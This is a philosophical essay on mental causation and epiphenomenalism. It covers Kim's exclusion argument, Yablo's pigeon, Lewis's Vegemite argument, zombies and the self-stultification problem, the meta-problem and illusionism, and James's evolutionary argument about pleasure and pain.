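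Ohmura and Kuniyoshi describe a system in which a higher level could control a lower one. The lower level consists of the states of neurons and synapses. Networks of these neurons compute functions, and the higher level selects some of these and combines them into an equation. A feedback mechanism measures how far the equation is from being true and adjusts the neurons until the error disappears. If the selection changes, the neurons have to adjust to a different equation. They treat the change of selection as a mental cause and the adjustment as its physical effect. If ":=" is replaced by "=" in the model, it becomes an ordinary physical system in which physical states determine everything.

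A thermostat works in a similar way. Turning the dial changes what the boiler does, but changing what the boiler does doesn't turn the dial. The temperature setting is clearly a cause, and it is also the physical position of a dial. The selection in Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's model likewise depends on physical circuits, so Kim could ask what the selection does that those circuits do not.

Kim could also restate his argument without mentioning causes. If the physical state of the brain now is enough to fix its state a moment later, there is nothing left for a distinct mental property to determine. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right that the equations of physics do not by themselves establish closure, but determinism raises the same difficulty. They say that they do not challenge Kim's argument, and that it does not apply to their model because he considered a single higher-level property and not a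 whole level with its own dynamics. It is hard to see why more such properties would help if each depends on something physical. They take no position on felt qualities considered by themselves, so even if their model succeeded completely, it would not show whether the hurtfulness of pain has any effect.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, recalls a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in a cupola at dawn, pointing and giving orders as the town wakes up. The boy thinks he is making the courthouse clock strike, but he isn't, because the turning of its cogwheel has already guaranteed that it will. But by the same reasoning, his decision to point doesn't move his finger, because events in his nervous system have already guaranteed that it will move.

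Yablo thinks the reasoning works for the clock but fails for the finger. In his best-known illustration, a pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet patch and pecks it. The patch's being scarlet was enough to cause the peck. If that ruled out every other property as a cause, the patch's redness would be irrelevant, which is absurd, because the pigeon learned to peck at red things.

Scarlet is a way of being red, so the two do not compete in the way that the boy and the cogwheel do. Philosophers call red a "determinable" and scarlet one of its "determinates". Red is in turn a determinate of being coloured, as *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* explains. Yablo thinks of redness as something like a part of scarletness, and a whole does not prevent its parts from having effects.

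Red seems to be a better candidate than scarlet for the cause of the pigeon's pecking. Yablo says that x "screens off" y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x been present without y. If the patch had been crimson, which is red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If the patch had been blue, which is a colour but not red, the pigeon would not have pecked, so being coloured does not screen off red. Yablo calls a cause "proportional" to its effect when it contains as much detail as the effect requires and no more, as red does here. If the trainer had rewarded the pigeon only for pecking at scarlet, it would not have pecked at the crimson patch, and scarlet would be the proportional cause.

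The cook would still have winced if the same pain had occurred with a few neurons firing slightly differently. The cook's reaction therefore didn't depend on the exact state of every neuron involved in the pain, so the pain is the better candidate for the cause of the wince.

One objection is that pains are not related to brain states as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* lists several conditions for that relation that pains and brain states fail to meet. For example, determinates of the same determinable must exclude one another, as scarlet and crimson do, since a patch can't be both colours all over. But it is not clear why a creature couldn't realise one mental state in two ways at once.

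Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that mental states can also cause effects they are not proportional to. A scanner might, for example, switch on a light only when it detects the cook's exact brain state. The light would have stayed off if the pain had been realised even slightly differently, so by Yablo's test only the brain state is the cause. Yet it seems natural to say that the pain set off the scanner. The process between the pain and the wince is rather like this, because exactly which neurons fire next depends on exactly which are firing now.

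Yablo's comparison also favors the pain by setting it against the exact state of every neuron. A neuroscientist would normally attribute the wince to a broader pattern of activity. If that pattern is present whenever a human being has this sort of pain, it is just as proportional to the wince as the pain is. The pain then has an advantage only if we consider creatures with different brains.

### Sharing the work

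Sydney Shoemaker proposed that a mental property has some of the causal powers of its realiser. Suppose the cook believes the shop shuts at five, sees that it is half past four, and concludes that it is time to leave. Many different brain states could realise the belief about the shop, and each would lead by its own route to a brain state that realises the conclusion. A particular realiser may also have powers irrelevant to the inference, such as producing a certain trace on a scanner. The only power that all the realisers share is the power to lead to the conclusion, and this is the power that belongs to the belief.

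On this view, the belief and its realiser both cause the conclusion, but they do not cause it twice. Similarly, when a man steps on someone's toe, he and his foot both hurt it, but the toe is injured only once.

Kim objected that this account assumes that the belief has causal powers, which is what it is supposed to prove. If the belief has such powers, it is plausible that they are among the powers of its realiser, but that does not show that it has any. The objection seems fair against anyone who claims to have proved that beliefs are causes. Shoemaker's account works better as an explanation of how beliefs could be causes without making the brain's work redundant. For beliefs that may be all we need, because it is hard to say what a belief about closing time would be if it had no tendency to affect what people conclude and do.

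### From beliefs to feelings

Pain is different because a description of its causal role still seems to leave out how it feels. Kim accepted this. He tried to save mental causation by defining a mental property by its causal role, finding the physical property that fills that role, and identifying the two in each case. He thought this would work for beliefs and desires but not for qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Closer to Truth quotes him as writing that "if functional reduction doesn't work for qualia, nothing will."

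In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim argues that the similarities and differences between felt qualities show up in behaviour, and that these are what matter for thinking. A cook who sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones needs the two colours to look different, but would sort them just as well if red and green had looked the other way round since birth. So the difference between the two experiences can have effects, even if the particular way that red looks does not. Kim calls such particular qualities a "mental residue" and concludes that physicalism is not quite true. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that this does not follow, because a quality that resists functional definition might still depend on the physical closely enough to satisfy a physicalist.

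The replies to Kim's main argument apply to felt qualities only with extra assumptions. Shapiro and Sober meant their reply to cover these qualities, and it does if the right brain state makes a feeling unavoidable. But anyone who thinks zombies are possible will say the brain state could have occurred without the feeling. For them, the idea of removing the pain and keeping the brain state is coherent, even though no experimenter can do it.

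Yablo's reply has a similar weakness. Anyone who understands colours can see why a scarlet thing must be red, but nobody can see why a certain pattern of neural firing must hurt. On Shoemaker's account, pain has the power to make people wince and complain. But if another feeling could have had the same power, his account doesn't explain what the hurting contributes.

A physicalist's best option is probably to identify the feeling with a brain property. Multiple realisation is less of an obstacle to this than to identifying beliefs with brain properties. Two creatures with very different brains can plausibly share the belief that there is food behind a rock, but we have much less reason to think that an octopus's pain feels exactly like ours. The way the cook's pain feels could therefore be identical to a property of human brains and have all the effects of that property. This would answer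 Kim, but it would not explain why that property feels the way it does.

### Lewis and the taste of Vegemite

David Lewis argued in 1988 that anyone who believes in irreducible facts about what experiences are like is committed to a form of epiphenomenalism. Suppose that someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time learns such a fact, as Mary seemed to when she saw red, and that V1 and V2 are two possibilities for that fact. Tasting Vegemite also puts the person into a physical state, P1. One possible law connects P1 with V1, and another connects P1 with V2. By assumption, all the physical facts are compatible with either law. So whether Vegemite tastes the V1 way or the V2 way makes no physical difference.

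Jackson had accepted epiphenomenalism in 1982, but Lewis's argument also applies to interactionists. Even if a non-physical taste moved particles in violation of physical law, a different taste that moved them in the same way would leave everything physical unchanged. Lewis assumed that epiphenomenalism is false, so he concluded that there are no irreducible facts about experience.

The argument may show less than it seems to, because V1 might cause an effect even if V2 could have caused it too. If a football team's reserve goalkeeper would have made exactly the same save, the choice of goalkeeper made no difference to the score, but the one on the pitch still made the save. Another reply is that V2 could not have caused the same effect, because what an experience feels like determines what it tends to cause. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch takes this view of pain.

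### Experience as the inside of matter

Bertrand Russell suggested in 1927 that physics describes only the structure of matter. It describes how an electron repels other electrons, for example, but not what an electron is apart from what it does. He thought that we learn something more about the matter of our brains from our own experiences. The view now called Russellian monism develops this idea, holding that experience, or something from which experience is built, is the inner nature of the things that physics describes.

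This view seems to neatly give experience a causal role. Physical causes would still be sufficient for every physical effect, but those causes would themselves include something experiential. Pain would not need to act on neurons from outside, because it would be part of what their activity is.

The philosopher Denis Robinson raised the possibility that Lewis's argument applies here too. Suppose a quark could have either of two inner natures. With suitable laws connecting each nature to the quark's behaviour, every physical measurement would come out the same in both cases. Which nature the quark has would then be as idle as the taste of Vegemite. The goalkeeper's defence is available again, and it is stronger here because something presumably has to do the repelling. But it gives a causal role to whatever the inner nature is, and we would still need a reason to think that this nature is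 anything like experience.

Russellian monism also faces a problem of scale. The cook's pain comes and goes while the particles in the cook's brain remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no felt quality that we experience all the time, so the inner nature of a single particle can't by itself be one of our sensations. The pain would have to come from many particles together, and a Russellian monist has to explain how their natures combine into a pain and why the combination has effects as a pain. Until someone does this, the view gives a causal role to the particles' inner natures but leaves it uncertain whether the cook's pain has one.

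### What "beyond information processing" means

People mean different things when they ask whether experience does anything beyond information processing. For a functionalist, experience has effects because it is part of the processing. Asking what else it does is like asking what addition contributes to working out a bill, apart from the arithmetic. On this view, if the experience were missing, some of the processing would be missing too.

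A physicalist who identifies pain with a property of human brains can say that pain helps carry out the processing, as water does in Block's hydraulic computer. Non-reductive physicalists who follow Yablo or Shoemaker think of pain as a less specific property of what the brain is doing. On their view, pain has effects of its own only in the sense that red does when a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one.

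Russellian monists hold that experience is "beyond" the processing because it belongs to the nature of whatever does the processing, which a description of signals and outputs omits. Epiphenomenalists hold that experience exists in addition to the processing but adds nothing to what the processing achieves. Illusionists would explain why people believe in felt qualities by describing more processing.

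Only interactionists claim that experience changes events from outside the physical world, so that a neuron might fire when physical causes alone would not have made it fire.

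## Knowing and talking about an experience that has no effects

An epiphenomenalist can explain why the cook pulls the hand away, and later buys a glove, without mentioning how the burn felt. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, finds this strange but not especially worrying, since the cook's thoughts are about pans and gloves. Thoughts about experience worry him more. "That's red!" is a judgement about a tomato, but "I'm having a red sensation now" is about an experience, and "Sensations are mysterious" is about experience in general. If experience contributes to any intelligent thought, we would expect it to contribute to thoughts about experience. But epiphenomenalists have to say that the cook would have said "that hurt" even if nothing had hurt, as long as the brain had done the same things.

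### The self-stultification argument

The philosopher William Robinson defends epiphenomenalism, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he describes this difficulty as the most powerful reason for rejecting it. Philosophers call it the self-stultification argument because, if it works, anyone who asserts epiphenomenalism undermines their own grounds for believing it. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, quotes Robinson's formulation, which for pain comes to this:

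1. A report of pain can express knowledge only if the pain helps to cause the report.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, pain never helps to cause a report.
3. Therefore, if epiphenomenalism is true, no report of pain expresses knowledge.

The first premise fits most of what people know about the world. Someone who says there is a penguin in the bathtub knows this only if a penguin helped cause them to say it. The conclusion would badly damage the case for epiphenomenalism, because epiphenomenalists rely on reports of experience. Huxley's evidence that nerves cause feelings was that people who stick pins in themselves feel pain, and Jackson's evidence that experience is not physical was that Mary would learn what red is like. If nobody can know what they feel, neither had this evidence.

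Sincerity raises a related problem. We normally think the cook says "that hurt" because the cook believes it hurt, and believes it because it did. If so, the pain would have a physical effect, the cook's words, by way of the belief. Epiphenomenalists must therefore deny either that pains cause beliefs about pain or that such beliefs cause anything people say.

### What a zombie means by "I am in pain"

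Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin writing a book about the mysteries of consciousness. The twin professes a love of deep greens and purples and argues with zombie materialists. It even imagines a zombie twin of its own, and pities it for worrying about a consciousness that twin lacks. Physical events in the twin's brain explain everything it types. The same events occur in Chalmers's brain, so they also explain what he types, whether or not he is conscious.

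He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It arises from four claims, all of which he thinks are probably true:

- The physical world is causally closed.
- Judgements about consciousness, meaning whatever states lead people to say what they do about it, follow from the physical facts.
- Consciousness does not follow logically from the physical facts.
- We know that we are conscious.

If physical causes explain our judgements about consciousness, and those causes could conceivably have occurred without it, we do not need consciousness to explain the judgements. This fits badly with the claim that we know we are conscious. When people know there is water in a glass, the water is normally part of the reason they think so. If we can explain a belief without supposing that its object exists, as we perhaps can with belief in UFOs, we usually start to doubt the belief.

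If the cook's zombie twin says "I am in pain", the words have the same physical causes as when the cook says them.

Whether the words are true depends on what the twin means by "pain". If it means a state that results from injury and makes people wince, the twin is in that state and its claim is true. But a zombie philosopher would insist that it meant the feeling, not just the state's causes and effects. Chalmers accepts that zombies mean this, so he counts the claim as false. An analysis by the philosopher Katalin Balog implies that zombies do have what they call consciousness. Chalmers objects that in a zombie world, the zombie Daniel Dennett is surely right and the zombie Chalmers is wrong. In *Dualism all the way down*, Yetter-Chappell (2022) goes further and argues that zombies have no beliefs at all, only the brain processes that underlie beliefs in people. On that view, the twin isn't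 mistaken about being in pain, because it has no more beliefs than a recording does.

Even if the twin does have a belief about its feelings, that belief may not be justified. On one common view, a belief's justification depends on the process that produced it. The same brain process operates in the cook and the twin, and everything the twin believes about its feelings is false, so the process does not seem to justify the twin's belief. But then it cannot justify the cook's belief either. Sydney Shoemaker concluded from an argument of this kind that zombies must be impossible. That conclusion may be premature, because the same process can be reliable in one setting and not in another, just as a compass works in an open field but not beside a magnet.

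Physicalists who identify the pain with a brain event can answer the self-stultification argument quickly, because on their view the pain does cause the report. Chalmers thinks they still face part of the paradox. If zombies are even conceivable, we can explain the words completely without implying that anyone feels anything, so the feeling adds nothing to the explanation. But this objection concerns how well we understand the connection between the pain and the words. It does not show that the pain failed to cause the words, or that the cook does not know about the pain.

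### Knowledge through a common cause

Robinson rejects the premise that a report of pain can express knowledge only if the pain helps to cause it. A falling barometer can let people know that a storm is coming, although the storm does not move the needle, because the two have a common cause. Similarly, Robinson says that the brain event that leads to the words "I am in pain" also causes the pain, so normally the words would not occur without the pain.

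He supports this by comparing the two causal diagrams. Nothing about the brain event that finally leads to speech shows whether pain was one of its causes or only a side effect of one of them. Robinson thinks this event conveys knowledge of the pain because it would not have occurred unless the pain had. Epiphenomenalists and interactionists can both say this.

The philosopher Dwayne Moore objects that two events can share a cause without having anything to do with each other. In his example, a twig floating down a stream knocks two grains of sand off a rock. The stream forks, and one grain soon hits the bank while the other drifts for a kilometre and catches on a log. Nobody could learn about one grain by looking at the other. Strøm-Hansen replies that this is because the grains end up where they do by chance. If a law guaranteed that one grain reached the bank only when the other caught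 on the log, we could learn about one by finding the other. Epiphenomenalists believe that laws of this kind connect brain events with experiences.

Moore also argued that such knowledge would depend on luck. He compared it to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, because in other possible worlds the brain event that causes reports of pain goes with itching or jealousy. But by this standard no clock is reliable, since any clock is broken in some possible world, and we only need a clock to work in ours.

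These objections therefore do not refute Robinson's reply, though the reply may not account for all the knowledge people seem to have. Chalmers points out that any sign can in principle occur without the thing it indicates. People seem to be certain that they are conscious, and they could not be certain if a sign were their only evidence.

### Learning the word "red"

Another reply starts from how children learn words for sensations. When a child looks at a tomato while an adult says "red", the tomato and the word each cause a pattern of activity in the child's brain, and after enough repetitions the brain links the two. According to epiphenomenalists, the pattern that the tomato causes also produces a sensation. So when that pattern later leads the child to say "I'm seeing red", the word is bound to match the kind of sensation that red things normally produce in that child. Illness or a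 slip of the tongue can cause a mismatch, but any theory has to allow for such mistakes.

This explains why people use such words consistently, but not how they know what their sensations are like. The training would have worked just as well if tomatoes had always given the child the sensation that other people get from grass. It would also have worked on a zombie, which would learn to say "I'm seeing red" at the right moments without having any sensations. Chalmers distinguishes my idea of whatever experience red things typically cause in me from my idea of what that experience is like. The training explains the first idea much better than the second.

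John Foster objected more broadly that he could not see how words in a public language could refer to private experiences if those experiences have no influence on speech. Yetter-Chappell replies that communication needs only a speaker who means something and a hearer who reliably comes to understand it. The cook's brain produces both the pain and the words, and the words act on the hearer's brain, which produces a thought about pain. People can also refer to numbers, which presumably cause nothing, but they can describe numbers by how they relate to one another. The quality of red is much harder to pick out this way, as the case of the child who sees tomatoes differently suggests.

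### Being acquainted with pain

Chalmers thinks it is a mistake to look for a reliable link between experiences and beliefs. People learn about tables and storms through chains of causes, but nothing separates people from their own experiences. Chalmers calls this direct relation "acquaintance". The cook has the pain and the twin does not, and the pain itself justifies the cook's belief in it. Critics object that the cook would have formed the same belief without the pain. Chalmers replies that the cook would then have lacked the evidence, but it does not follow that the cook lacks it now.

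He also suggests that an experience can be part of a belief about it. Yetter-Chappell compares this to asking for the name of the song that goes "bum bum bum", where the speaker uses the tune to refer to it. Similarly, a cook who thinks "it feels like this" uses the pain to think about it. The twin has no pain to use, so it cannot have the same belief.

Robert Kirk argued that epiphenomenalists cannot explain how anyone becomes acquainted with an experience. He imagined that the brain processes responsible for experiences also produce tiny electrical currents that mirror those processes and have no effect on them. Nobody could notice, remember or think about the currents, and experiences without effects seem to be in the same position.

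Yetter-Chappell answers that experiences, unlike the currents, are parts of the person who has them. A pain cannot exist unless someone feels it. She thinks that beliefs are also at least partly made of experience, so no cause is needed to connect a person to a pain. In her view, Kirk's objection seems convincing only if we assume that the person is a brain and then ask how a separate experience could be connected to it.

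Her answer is consistent, but if conscious thoughts are made of experience, and experience has no physical effects, then conscious thoughts do not affect what anyone says. Yetter-Chappell accepts this. On her view, when someone announces that the tea is ready, their brain produces both the words and the conscious thought, but the thought does not produce the words. Someone who became an epiphenomenalist because of the special nature of feelings must now say that all conscious thinking has no effects, including the conscious reasoning that seemed to lead to epiphenomenalism.

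Yetter-Chappell concedes that under different laws connecting brains with experience, people might have felt pain and thought that it was good. She suggests that the actual laws may be sensible because a benevolent God chose them, because sensible laws are more probable to begin with, or because we were lucky.

Acquaintance may also not provide the certainty that Chalmers wants. He reports Tim Bayne's objection that it has the same weakness as a merely reliable link. Chalmers also allows that distracted people sometimes misjudge their experiences. If someone can have one experience while believing they are having another, having an experience is not enough for knowing about it.

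### Remembering pain

Days after the burn, the cook remembers how much it hurt. If pain has no effects, it cannot have left a trace in memory. Chalmers and Yetter-Chappell say that the brain event underlying the pain left the trace, and that the brain later uses the trace to produce a new experience resembling the old one. Anthony Rudd objected that this preserves only the appearance of memory. Chalmers does not think it matters much whether we call this memory. If someone insists that real memory requires a causal link to the experience, he is willing to say that we "pseudo-remember" our experiences.

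Michael Pauen argues that memory raises a deeper problem for epiphenomenalists. They believe that psychophysical laws link physical states to experiences, but they admit that the physical world could have been exactly the same without those laws. Testing such a law would require comparing many brain events with the accompanying experiences. Most of those experiences are in the past, and the brain would contain the same memory traces if they had been different or had never occurred. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Michael Pauen* page, he concludes that such laws cannot be established even from the first-person perspective. This is also a problem for Robinson's reply, which depends on a law connecting the brain event with the pain. We trust barometers because people have compared them with storms, and storms, unlike experiences in the epiphenomenalist view, affected the records people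 kept.

Alexander Staudacher answered that Pauen asks too much. Nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat receiving false signals, but most people still think they know that tables and chairs exist. Staudacher also argued that interactionists face similar doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a similar problem for physicalists. Pain might be identical to a brain state combined with a phase of the moon, while memory depends on the brain state alone. People would then remember pains they had never felt, and no evidence could reveal the mistake.

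Staudacher is right that epiphenomenalists do not have to rule out every possibility. But the existence of a table would explain why people keep seeing it and bumping into it, whereas past pains explain nothing about present memories if epiphenomenalism is true. Epiphenomenalists can still appeal to simplicity, since it would be odd if a brain state that comes with pain now had not come with pain last week. This argument is reasonable, and physicalists need something like it to dismiss the moon, but it means that epiphenomenalists believe in their past pains because of a general assumption about laws and not because they remember them.

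### Other people's pain

Epiphenomenalists argue that we can infer other people's feelings from the causes of those feelings. Other people have bodies very like ours, so they probably hurt when something burns them. This is a reply to the objection that we cannot infer feelings from behaviour if feelings do not cause it. Robinson considers reasoning from causes safer than reasoning from behaviour, since very different causes can have similar effects. The argument works about as well for epiphenomenalists as for anyone else, provided that they know about their own pain. It gives less guidance about creatures whose bodies are very different from ours.

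### Why people say they are conscious

Chalmers calls the question of why brain processes come with experience the "hard problem", because we could explain everything that the brain does and still not know the answer. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) asks why people think there is a hard problem, which he calls the meta-problem. This includes why they say that experience could not be physical, that Mary learns something new, or that someone else might see green where they see red. These statements are behaviour, so psychologists and neuroscientists should be able to explain them by their usual methods. In 2018 Chalmers knew of no experiments on people's intuitions about zombies or Mary. The meta-problem has interested many theorists, though, and a special issue of one journal contained 39 responses to him, according to Closer to Truth's *Meta-problem of consciousness*.

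Chalmers had already sketched a possible answer in *The Conscious Mind*. Suppose a system can report what it perceives but has no information about how its own sensors work. If someone asks how it knows there is a red tricycle in front of it, it will probably answer that it just sees one. If they ask how it knows the tricycle is red, it can only say that it looks red. To such a system, red would look one way and blue another, and it might wonder why. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* makes the related argument that a particular way of processing sensory input would make agents puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world.

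Illusionists, who think that felt qualities only seem to exist, use answers like these in a debunking argument. The argument extends Jackson's later reasoning about Mary to everyone's belief in felt qualities. If we can fully explain that belief without the qualities, it is no evidence that they exist. Atheists reason similarly when they explain religious belief by people's need for comfort and community. Chalmers thinks the best arguments for illusionism are of this kind, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify continued confidence in consciousness after someone had explained away all our intuitions about it.

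Realists, who think that felt qualities exist, reply that the comparison with religion fails. People arguably came to believe in gods to explain other things, such as the order in nature, and they can drop the belief if they find a better explanation. But pain is one of the things we want to explain, and nobody came to believe in it to explain why people wince. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* argues that illusionists challenge only our justification for believing in experience, that this challenge is the old paradox again, and that acquaintance resolves it. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) also supports acquaintance, but admits that it is unclear how acquaintance with experience can provide data for a theory of it. This difficulty is greater for an epiphenomenalist, because theories consist of what people say and write, and acquaintance with an experience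 that has no effects does not influence either.

Many realists consider illusionism incoherent, because they think that if someone seems to be in pain, they are in pain. Beghetto, in *The Realist Dilemma*, explains how illusionists can reject this principle. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, defends realism without relying on experiments, while Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that realism is incoherent. Melnikov (2026), in *Феноменальное сознание* ("Phenomenal Consciousness"), draws on David Hume's argument against miracles to argue that realism is inconsistent with the view that nature is all there is. Hume thought that a witness to a miracle was always more likely to be mistaken than a law of nature was to have been broken, and an illusionist can make a similar argument about people who report non-physical feelings.

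The debunking argument requires a complete explanation of our beliefs that leaves experience out. Interactionists deny that there is one, since they think experience helps cause the beliefs. Physicalists can say that an explanation in terms of brain events already includes experience, described in another way. Epiphenomenalists can give neither reply, because they agree that non-experiential causes fully explain everything people say about their feelings. Their claim to know about experience therefore depends almost entirely on acquaintance, and acquaintance cannot be the reason they say they have acquaintance.

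## Whether natural selection shows that experience has effects

Burns harm people, and they also hurt. The obvious explanation is that evolution made injuries painful so that animals would avoid them. If so, pain must have effects, because natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects.

The evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism may be older than epiphenomenalism itself. Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, notes that it is often credited to an 1870 edition of Herbert Spencer's *The Principles of Psychology*, published four years before Huxley's lecture. Karl Popper later based his version only on the fact that experience evolved. William James based his on the match between how things feel and what they do to the body, and his version is much harder to answer.

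### Popper's argument and the polar bear

Popper wrote in 1978 that if Huxley had been right, the mind would be useless and so could not have evolved by natural selection. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, sets out the reasoning like this:

1. Experience evolved.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience is useless.
3. Useless traits do not evolve.
4. Therefore, epiphenomenalism is false.

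The third premise is false, as Jackson showed in 1982 with the example of the polar bear. Polar bears evolved thick coats because thick coats are warm. The coats' weight slows the bears down, but it evolved anyway because it came with the warmth. Gaudry (2018), in *Liking What's Good for You*, gives male nipples as another example of a trait that evolved without helping anyone to survive. An epiphenomenalist can likewise say that natural selection favoured certain brain processes because of what they made animals do, and that the laws of nature attach experiences to those processes.

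The comparison isn't exact, because the coat's weight has physical effects and follows from the physics of fur, whereas nobody can see why a brain process should come with an experience. The epiphenomenalist has to add a psychophysical law to connect the two. But the example is enough to answer Popper. In one way, an experience without effects is even easier to account for than a heavy coat, because selection would tend to favor a lighter coat that was just as warm but could never remove an experience that made no difference to the animal.

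William James had tried a similar argument a century earlier in *Are We Automata?* (1879). He wrote that consciousness evolved slowly, as useful organs do, but he saw that he also had to say what it was useful for. He thought that a large brain responds to such slight influences that, left to itself, it would produce behaviour as random as a throw of dice. Consciousness, he suggested, might load the dice in favour of the animal's interests. In support, he pointed out that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes habitual.

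We would expect this if consciousness helps people choose, but also if hesitating simply involves more of the kind of brain activity that produces experience. James conceded that an unstable brain might act appropriately on average without help from consciousness. Learning changes the connections between neurons, so the brain has a physical way of making appropriate actions more likely.

### One trait or two?

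Experience can be called a by-product only if it is a separate trait from whatever selection favoured. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, points out that biologists have no agreed way of deciding where one trait ends and another begins. This matters because many recent accounts of why experience evolved rely on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Suppose valence evolved because it steers animals towards some things and away from others. Experience is then an adaptation if it belongs to the same trait as valence, but otherwise it looks like a by-product of selection for valence.

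Some philosophers think that valence is a felt quality, so it cannot exist without being felt. Others, including Peter Carruthers, think that it represents how good or bad something is for the animal, and that such a representation need not be conscious. Slugs and snails have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and directs them to approach or withdraw. The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt suspect that this circuit has too few neurons to produce experiences. If they are right and the labels count as valence, valence can guide behavior without being felt.

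Even if valence were always felt, selection might not have favoured the feeling. Mikhalevich imagines that all feathers are blue because of some quirk in how they develop. Every wing would then be blue, but selection would not have favoured the blueness, because a wing of another colour would fly just as well. Similarly, to show that experience is an adaptation, we would have to show that valence would work less well if nobody felt it. Epiphenomenalists deny this, so we can't refute them just by counting experience and valence as one trait.

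Mikhalevich also warns against treating by-product explanations as an admission of defeat. They require an account of which trait selection favoured and how the other trait came along with it, so they may be harder to establish than ordinary adaptive explanations. Epiphenomenalists can use the biology of the brain to identify the favoured trait, but to explain why experience came with it they have only a psychophysical law, which they cannot derive from anything more basic.

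### James on pleasure and pain

James made his better-known argument in the same essay and repeated it almost word for word in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds and poison feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. Spencer had explained this by saying that natural selection would kill off any animals that enjoyed what harmed them.

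James pointed out that this explanation works only if enjoyment affects what animals do. An animal that liked suffocating would "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes" if the pleasure made it put its head under water. But if pleasure and pain have no effects, an animal could like suffocating and still come up for air. We could likewise enjoy being burned and find breathing agonizing without behaving any differently.

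Even Robinson, an epiphenomenalist, considers this a formidable argument. Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets it out in steps that come to this:

1. Things that benefit us are mostly pleasant, and things that harm us are mostly unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness have no effects on behaviour, nothing explains this match.
3. If they do have effects on behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
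4. Therefore, the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

The polar bear example doesn't answer this argument, because it shows how feelings without effects could have evolved but not why they fit the situations in which they occur. The bear's coat could not have been that thick without being heavy, but as far as anyone can see, the brain state that made the cook let go of the pan could have occurred without pain.

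In a footnote to the 1879 essay, James considered an objection based on breathing. We hardly notice breathing until something stops it, and then we feel terrible. An epiphenomenalist could say that this distress, like other pains, is only a sign of a blocked nervous impulse. James replied that this might be true of breathing but not of feelings such as hunger. He added that breathing might have become automatic only after conscious feelings had guided it for many generations. That suggestion depends on the inheritance of acquired habits, which biologists no longer accept as he understood it. But James didn't need the suggestion, because the objection doesn't explain why a blocked impulse should feel bad instead of good.

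### Harmful pleasures

Many people enjoy getting drunk, although it is bad for them. James thought that such exceptions involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Fick, who said that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or have nerves that could tolerate it.

Gaudry explains the pleasures of sugar and salt in a similar way. Sugar was scarce for hunter-gatherers, and those who could turn any excess into fat were better prepared for food shortages. Hunter-gatherers also needed salt to replace what they lost in sweat. Both are now cheap and plentiful, and contribute to obesity and high blood pressure. These cases support the idea that selection shaped what people enjoy, because our pleasures fit our ancestors' circumstances better than our own.

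But they don't show that pleasure has effects. People keep seeking sweet things even when these harm them, so pleasure seems to follow what the brain is disposed to pursue, whether or not it is beneficial. This would be true whether pleasure drove the pursuit or was a side effect of the brain activity that drove it.

### Are the patterns too precise to be a by-product?

Klein (2019) argues in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* that epiphenomenalists have underestimated James. James knew about by-products and thought the paralysing fear of heights was one, because people vary so much in how strongly they feel it and it does more harm than good to an animal built for climbing. Klein says the pleasures and pains in James's argument differ from this fear because they follow innate patterns that are universal among humans and systematically linked to brain states.

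Klein compares these patterns to features that biologists readily accept as adaptations. One is the pecten, a structure in the eyes of birds with an extensive network of blood vessels. Biologists believed it was an adaptation before they had a good explanation of its function, because it seemed too complex to have evolved without selection. Precision is another sign of selection. When an insect lands on an Australian triggerplant, a column swings up and dabs it with pollen, which works only if the column and petals have the right dimensions.

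Pain seems both complex and precise. In 1877, the writer Grant Allen compiled a long catalogue of pains, from chapped lips and corns to gallstones and amputations. Almost everyone finds a broken limb worse than a pulled-out hair, and worse pain usually comes with greater damage. The kind of feeling also fits the body's needs, since dehydrated people want water and people short of sodium crave salt. Klein concludes that selection very probably shaped these feelings, which it could not have done if they had no effects.

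But an epiphenomenalist can say that selection shaped only the brain. A triggerplant's shadow moves as precisely as the plant does, although selection never favoured the shadow. If the brain responds more strongly to a broken leg than to a pulled hair, and a simple psychophysical law links stronger responses to more intense feelings, the feelings would match the brain's pattern, however elaborate it was. Mikhalevich warns that experience may accompany complex brain processes without being complex itself.

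The variety and precision of pains therefore add less to James's argument than Klein suggests. But the epiphenomenalist still has to explain why stronger responses to damage feel worse rather than better.

### Does having effects explain the match?

One reply is that pleasure is whatever feeling the brain's reward system produces. Selection connected this system to food, water and rest because animals with those connections survived, so all three were bound to feel pleasant. Unpleasant feelings would similarly come from the brain processes that make animals avoid things.

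This is not a good explanation without an account of why the reward system produces pleasure and not pain. But as Mørch explains, critics such as Robinson and Joseph Corabi argue that people who think feelings have effects face the same problem. Corabi (2014) claims in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* that his version of this criticism is decisive.

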